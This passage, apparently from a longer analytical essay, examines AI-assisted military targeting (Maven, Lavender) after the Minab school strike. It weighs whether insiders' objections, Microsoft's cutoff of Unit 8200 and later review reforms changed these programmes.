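Faster analysis can also protect civilians. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite research by Larry Lewis finding that misidentification accounted for nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. Better recognition software could prevent some of these casualties.

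If software halved these mistakes, civilian casualties per strike would fall by about a quarter, but carrying out a third more strikes would cancel the gain. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, told the Post that the technology was "a game-changer" for pace, though he did not think it was one for quality.

### Baker's argument about Minab

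The strike on the Iranian school quickly drew attention to AI. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) treated it as having brought long-standing concerns about AI targeting to the fore, though nobody had established what part AI played. A column in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), objected that the debate about AI obscured the people to blame.

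Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian in 2026 that speed and neglected data explained the strike better than a chatbot did. This puts the blame on how the military organised its work, which is close to Bauman's subject, but does not require comparing American officers with Nazis.

The evidence mostly supports Baker, because the label marking the school as military was older than Project Maven. Each office could do its own part without asking whether the building was still military, which is what Bauman meant by technical responsibility. Baker's view is also consistent with AI having contributed by speeding up the planning.

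As far as anyone knows, nobody wanted to hit a school at Minab, and the strike was a failure by the military's own standards. In the older cases, soldiers judged by body count were rewarded for killing people who were not fighters, and the Nazi system killed its intended victims. Minab is therefore closer to an industrial accident than to industrialised killing, although a factory owner who ignores warnings and speeds up the production line is still responsible for the accident.

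## Has objection from inside changed military AI programmes?

Public evidence suggests that insiders have changed very little. Their clearest success is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200, and even that may not have changed what the unit does. American commanders tightened their procedures after the Minab strike, but mainly because a missile had hit a school. Meanwhile, the number of people using the Maven Smart System doubled in nine months.

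### A test for influence

An objection probably influenced a change if the change came after it, the people who made the change cited the objection or acted on the same information, and no other cause explains the change better.

Suppose an analyst complains in January that reviews are too short, a bad strike makes headlines in June, and her commander lengthens the reviews in July. The analyst was right, but the commander would probably have acted without her complaint. If the commander had instead lengthened the reviews in February and quoted her figures in the order, it would be hard to explain the change without her complaint.

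The test will miss some successes, because a commander who gives staff more time after a private conversation is unlikely to announce it. For example, Israeli units varied widely in how carefully they checked Lavender's output, and some of the stricter ones may have had an officer who insisted on careful checks.

Some complaints get quick results. When Maven could not recognise Russian tanks in the snow in 2022, staff sent new images to the United States and engineers retrained the algorithms. The complaint clearly changed the programme, but it was hardly dissent, since everyone involved wanted the software to find more tanks. Commanders have much less reason to welcome an objection that would slow the work or shorten the target list.

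It can be hard to tell whether an objection or something else changed a policy, as with the Israeli army's limits on civilian deaths. The army lowered them in November 2023 and again by late January 2024. Between those changes, air force analysts urged more drone surveillance. They might have influenced the second change, but their warnings reportedly led to little action for weeks, and the army was also trying to save bombs.

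Unit 8200 also looked for more Arabic speakers after the Hamas attack, as critics of its language software would have wanted. The officer who admitted that the earlier approach was wrong said the war had made this clear. By then, the unit had reportedly removed several of the critics.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, the two outlets that first described Lavender. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, people in the unit had an unofficial slogan for the scale of the collection, "a million calls an hour".

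Microsoft opened a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, according to Microsoft (2025). On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but he did not name Unit 8200. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

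Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which he said was based partly on "sources outside Microsoft" who had information the company could not access. He did not say who they were. The Guardian said it had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence and had obtained leaked company documents. Some of its sources who had served in Unit 8200 said the unit had used the stored calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza.

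The decision therefore rested partly on information from inside the unit, which guided Microsoft's search, and partly on what the company found in its own records. Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from looking at the recordings, so it searched its financial records, documents and messages. These supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

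Pressure from Microsoft's employees is the main rival explanation. Smith acknowledged that many of them cared about the issue, and protesters, including some employees, had occupied his office in August. But employees had been protesting for months without this result. In May 2025 Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. That review followed reporting by Mednick and colleagues at the Associated Press, who had also spoken to an Israeli intelligence officer. Unlike the AP's reporting, the August article described a specific breach of Microsoft's terms of service in enough detail for the company to check. Employee pressure probably helped, but the new information better explains the timing.

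It is less certain that the sources were objecting. An intelligence officer can describe a system to a journalist out of anger, pride or a wish to settle scores. If they were objecting, their testimony counts as objection from inside that influenced Microsoft.

There is much less evidence that it changed Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft cut off the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. The digital rights group EFF also wrote to Amazon and received no acknowledgement.

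In his statement, Smith discussed surveillance but did not mention targeting. If an officer had told the Guardian only that analysts had 20 seconds to approve each target, Microsoft might have found no breach of its terms of service.

### New checks after Minab

Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, is the fullest public account of what the American military changed. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information and have stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

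The changes are a sensible response to what went wrong. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, so a check of public sources would probably have found it.

But the changes do not fix the fault that kept the analyst's 2019 note from reaching anyone. Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst spots another converted building, someone still has to change the entry or rely on Maven to flag the problem each time a planner picks that target.

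Palantir said the new function can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed" (Bloomberg, quoted by Erfan). How much it helps depends on whether people keep checking. Suppose 100 entries are wrong and reviewers on their own would miss 50. If the function catches 60 and reviewers catch half of the other 40, only 20 get through. If reviewers leave the checking to the software, 40 get through. If the function catches only 40 and reviewers still rely on it, 60 get through, more than the 50 they would miss without it. Some staff had reportedly relied on Maven to catch stale data even before it was designed to do so.

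Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot know if its tools are making things better or worse. The reported changes mostly concern what happens before a strike.

The analyst's note had identified the problem seven years earlier, but it fails the test for influence. Nobody acted on it until the school had been destroyed, and the deaths would have forced some change without the note. The alerts about old data that commanders bypassed fail the test for the same reason. At most, the note made it harder for officials to argue that nobody could have known, and may have led them to focus on how staff share information.

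Palantir also had commercial reasons to act. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as anticipating a challenge in "a divided Washington". The article appeared two weeks after the Republicans' midterm losses, but Palantir had added the function by September, so those losses cannot have caused it. The company may still have expected tougher questions from Congress.

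### Congress and calls for a pause

In March 2026, 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. The House letter asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). One lawmaker complained that 80 days had passed without the United States taking responsibility. The Pentagon had still not published its findings six months later.

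The March letters were a response to the strike and to press reports, since the story of the analyst's note was not yet widely known. Senator Kaine's later letter cited the analyst. Oliverio reports that by the September 2026 hearing, witnesses were telling Congress that human approval may not be enough. Israeli officers had said something similar about Lavender two years earlier. Insiders have therefore influenced the debate, or at least supplied much of its evidence. This is weaker influence than changing a programme, because letters and hearings do not give analysts more time to review each file.

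A law could do that, but the Pentagon would have to carry it out. The Pentagon created its civilian-protection center at Congress's direction, and Hegseth later cut most of the staff who did civilian-protection work.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The Minab strike, on the first morning of the war, would have triggered such a rule.

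A pause would have been most useful if staff had used it to recheck the target list. Switching Maven off alone would not have corrected the school's entry, which was older than the software. Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit a pause, or try to provoke one by placing civilians near a target. A narrower rule might partly answer this objection by pausing strikes only on fixed sites with old intelligence, while allowing attacks on missile launchers to continue.

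International calls for a moratorium have mostly concerned autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, asked countries in 2013 to suspend work on them. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start drafting rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

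These rules may not cover Maven or Lavender, because an officer still approves each attack. A government could sign a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and still give that officer only 20 seconds to decide. The drafters could prevent this by defining what counts as human intervention, for example by requiring that the officer have enough time and information to reject a target.

### Results of the test

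| Change | After an objection? | Did decision-makers cite it or use the same information? | Better explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrained Maven to find tanks in snow, 2022 | Yes | Yes, they used images that staff sent back | None apparent | Passes, but was barely dissent |
| Israel lowered its limits on civilian deaths, 2023–24 | Partly | Not publicly | A need to save bombs | Not shown |
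| Unit 8200 sought more Arabic speakers, after October 2023 | Yes | An officer conceded the critics' point but cited the war | The Hamas attack | Fails |
| Microsoft cut off some services, September 2025 | Yes, if the sources were objecting | Yes, Smith credited reporting that drew on them | Employee protests, in part | Passes for Microsoft, but not for the unit |
| Central Command tightened its reviews, 2026 | Yes, seven years after the note | They addressed a similar fault | The deaths at Minab | Fails |
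| Palantir added its re-review function, 2026 | Yes | As above | The deaths, and Palantir's commercial interests | Fails |
| Congress held a hearing on AI targeting, September 2026 | Yes | Witnesses raised similar concerns | The deaths at Minab | Influenced the debate at most |

The table omits public letters by reservists because they were mostly about a war or an occupation, and their clearest result was that the military dismissed many of the signers.

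Dean Korsak's complaint about the Baghuz strike had more effect than most of these objections, though it concerned an ordinary airstrike rather than an AI programme. It helped bring about a high-level review and added to the pressure for the civilian-harm reforms of 2022. Hegseth began to dismantle those reforms less than three years later.

### Maven keeps growing

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). "Everybody wants this", he said. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the result of combining the software with new ways of working "magic on the battlefield".

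Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a status meant to give it stable long-term funding. His memo was dated 9 March, nine days after the Minab strike, while investigators were still trying to establish what had happened. Every regional command was already using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

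In August, a second memo told agencies to find uses for Palantir's software. The memo did not give the justifications normally required for awarding work without competition (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*). Pentagon officials left many questions about the guidance unanswered (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

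This growth suggests that doubts about the system have not made the Pentagon hesitate. It does not prove that the objectors were wrong or ignored. A programme can become safer as it expands, and many of the new users probably do work unrelated to choosing targets. Frank Whitworth, who clashed with Maven's founder over how to check targets, later led the agency that took over much of the programme.

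Oversight has shrunk in the same period. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which checks whether weapons and software work in realistic conditions, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cut would save about $300 million a year. The services also test their own equipment, but they have more reason than an independent office to want a programme to succeed. The cuts to civilian-harm staff left fewer than 20 across the department, or at most one for every 5,000 Maven users.

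### Do suppliers have more power than insiders?

A supplier can withdraw a service, but if an analyst refuses to work, someone on the next shift can usually take over. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's article, while Korsak had waited more than two years for the Pentagon to order its high-level review.

But militaries can replace suppliers too. More than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, according to Democracy Now!, and the protest led Google to withdraw in 2018. Maven continued because Palantir took Google's place shortly afterwards, as CSIS notes. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

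The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was a harder test, because Anthropic's language model, Claude, was already part of Maven. The company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Contractors warned that removing Claude from classified work could take months and slow active operations, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In August a federal judge ruled the label illegal and permanently blocked it (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*).

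Anthropic had more leverage than Google because it was harder to replace quickly and could challenge its punishment in court. A soldier who loses a post after an argument rarely has a comparable remedy. However, the company's two conditions allowed decision support, so Claude could help propose targets in Iran as long as people approved the strikes. Many of the Israeli officers found this kind of arrangement inadequate. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both conditions in full, an analyst with six minutes per file would not have gained any more time.

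Suppliers also depend on insiders for information. Microsoft could see how much storage its customer was using, but not what the recordings contained or how analysts used them. An analyst in the unit might know both but have no power over the contract. The Microsoft case worked as well as it did because insiders told a newspaper what they knew, at some legal risk, and the information reached Microsoft, which could act on it.

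A supplier could use the same knowledge without withdrawing. Palantir could, for example, stop users from approving a fixed target until they had opened a recent image of it. The Pentagon would have to agree, but an analyst's complaint about rushed reviews might be more likely to succeed as a proposed software change than as an objection to her commander's orders.

This would not have helped the officers who objected to Lavender. The army built that system itself, so even a sympathetic supplier could have withdrawn only the cloud services and other tools around it.
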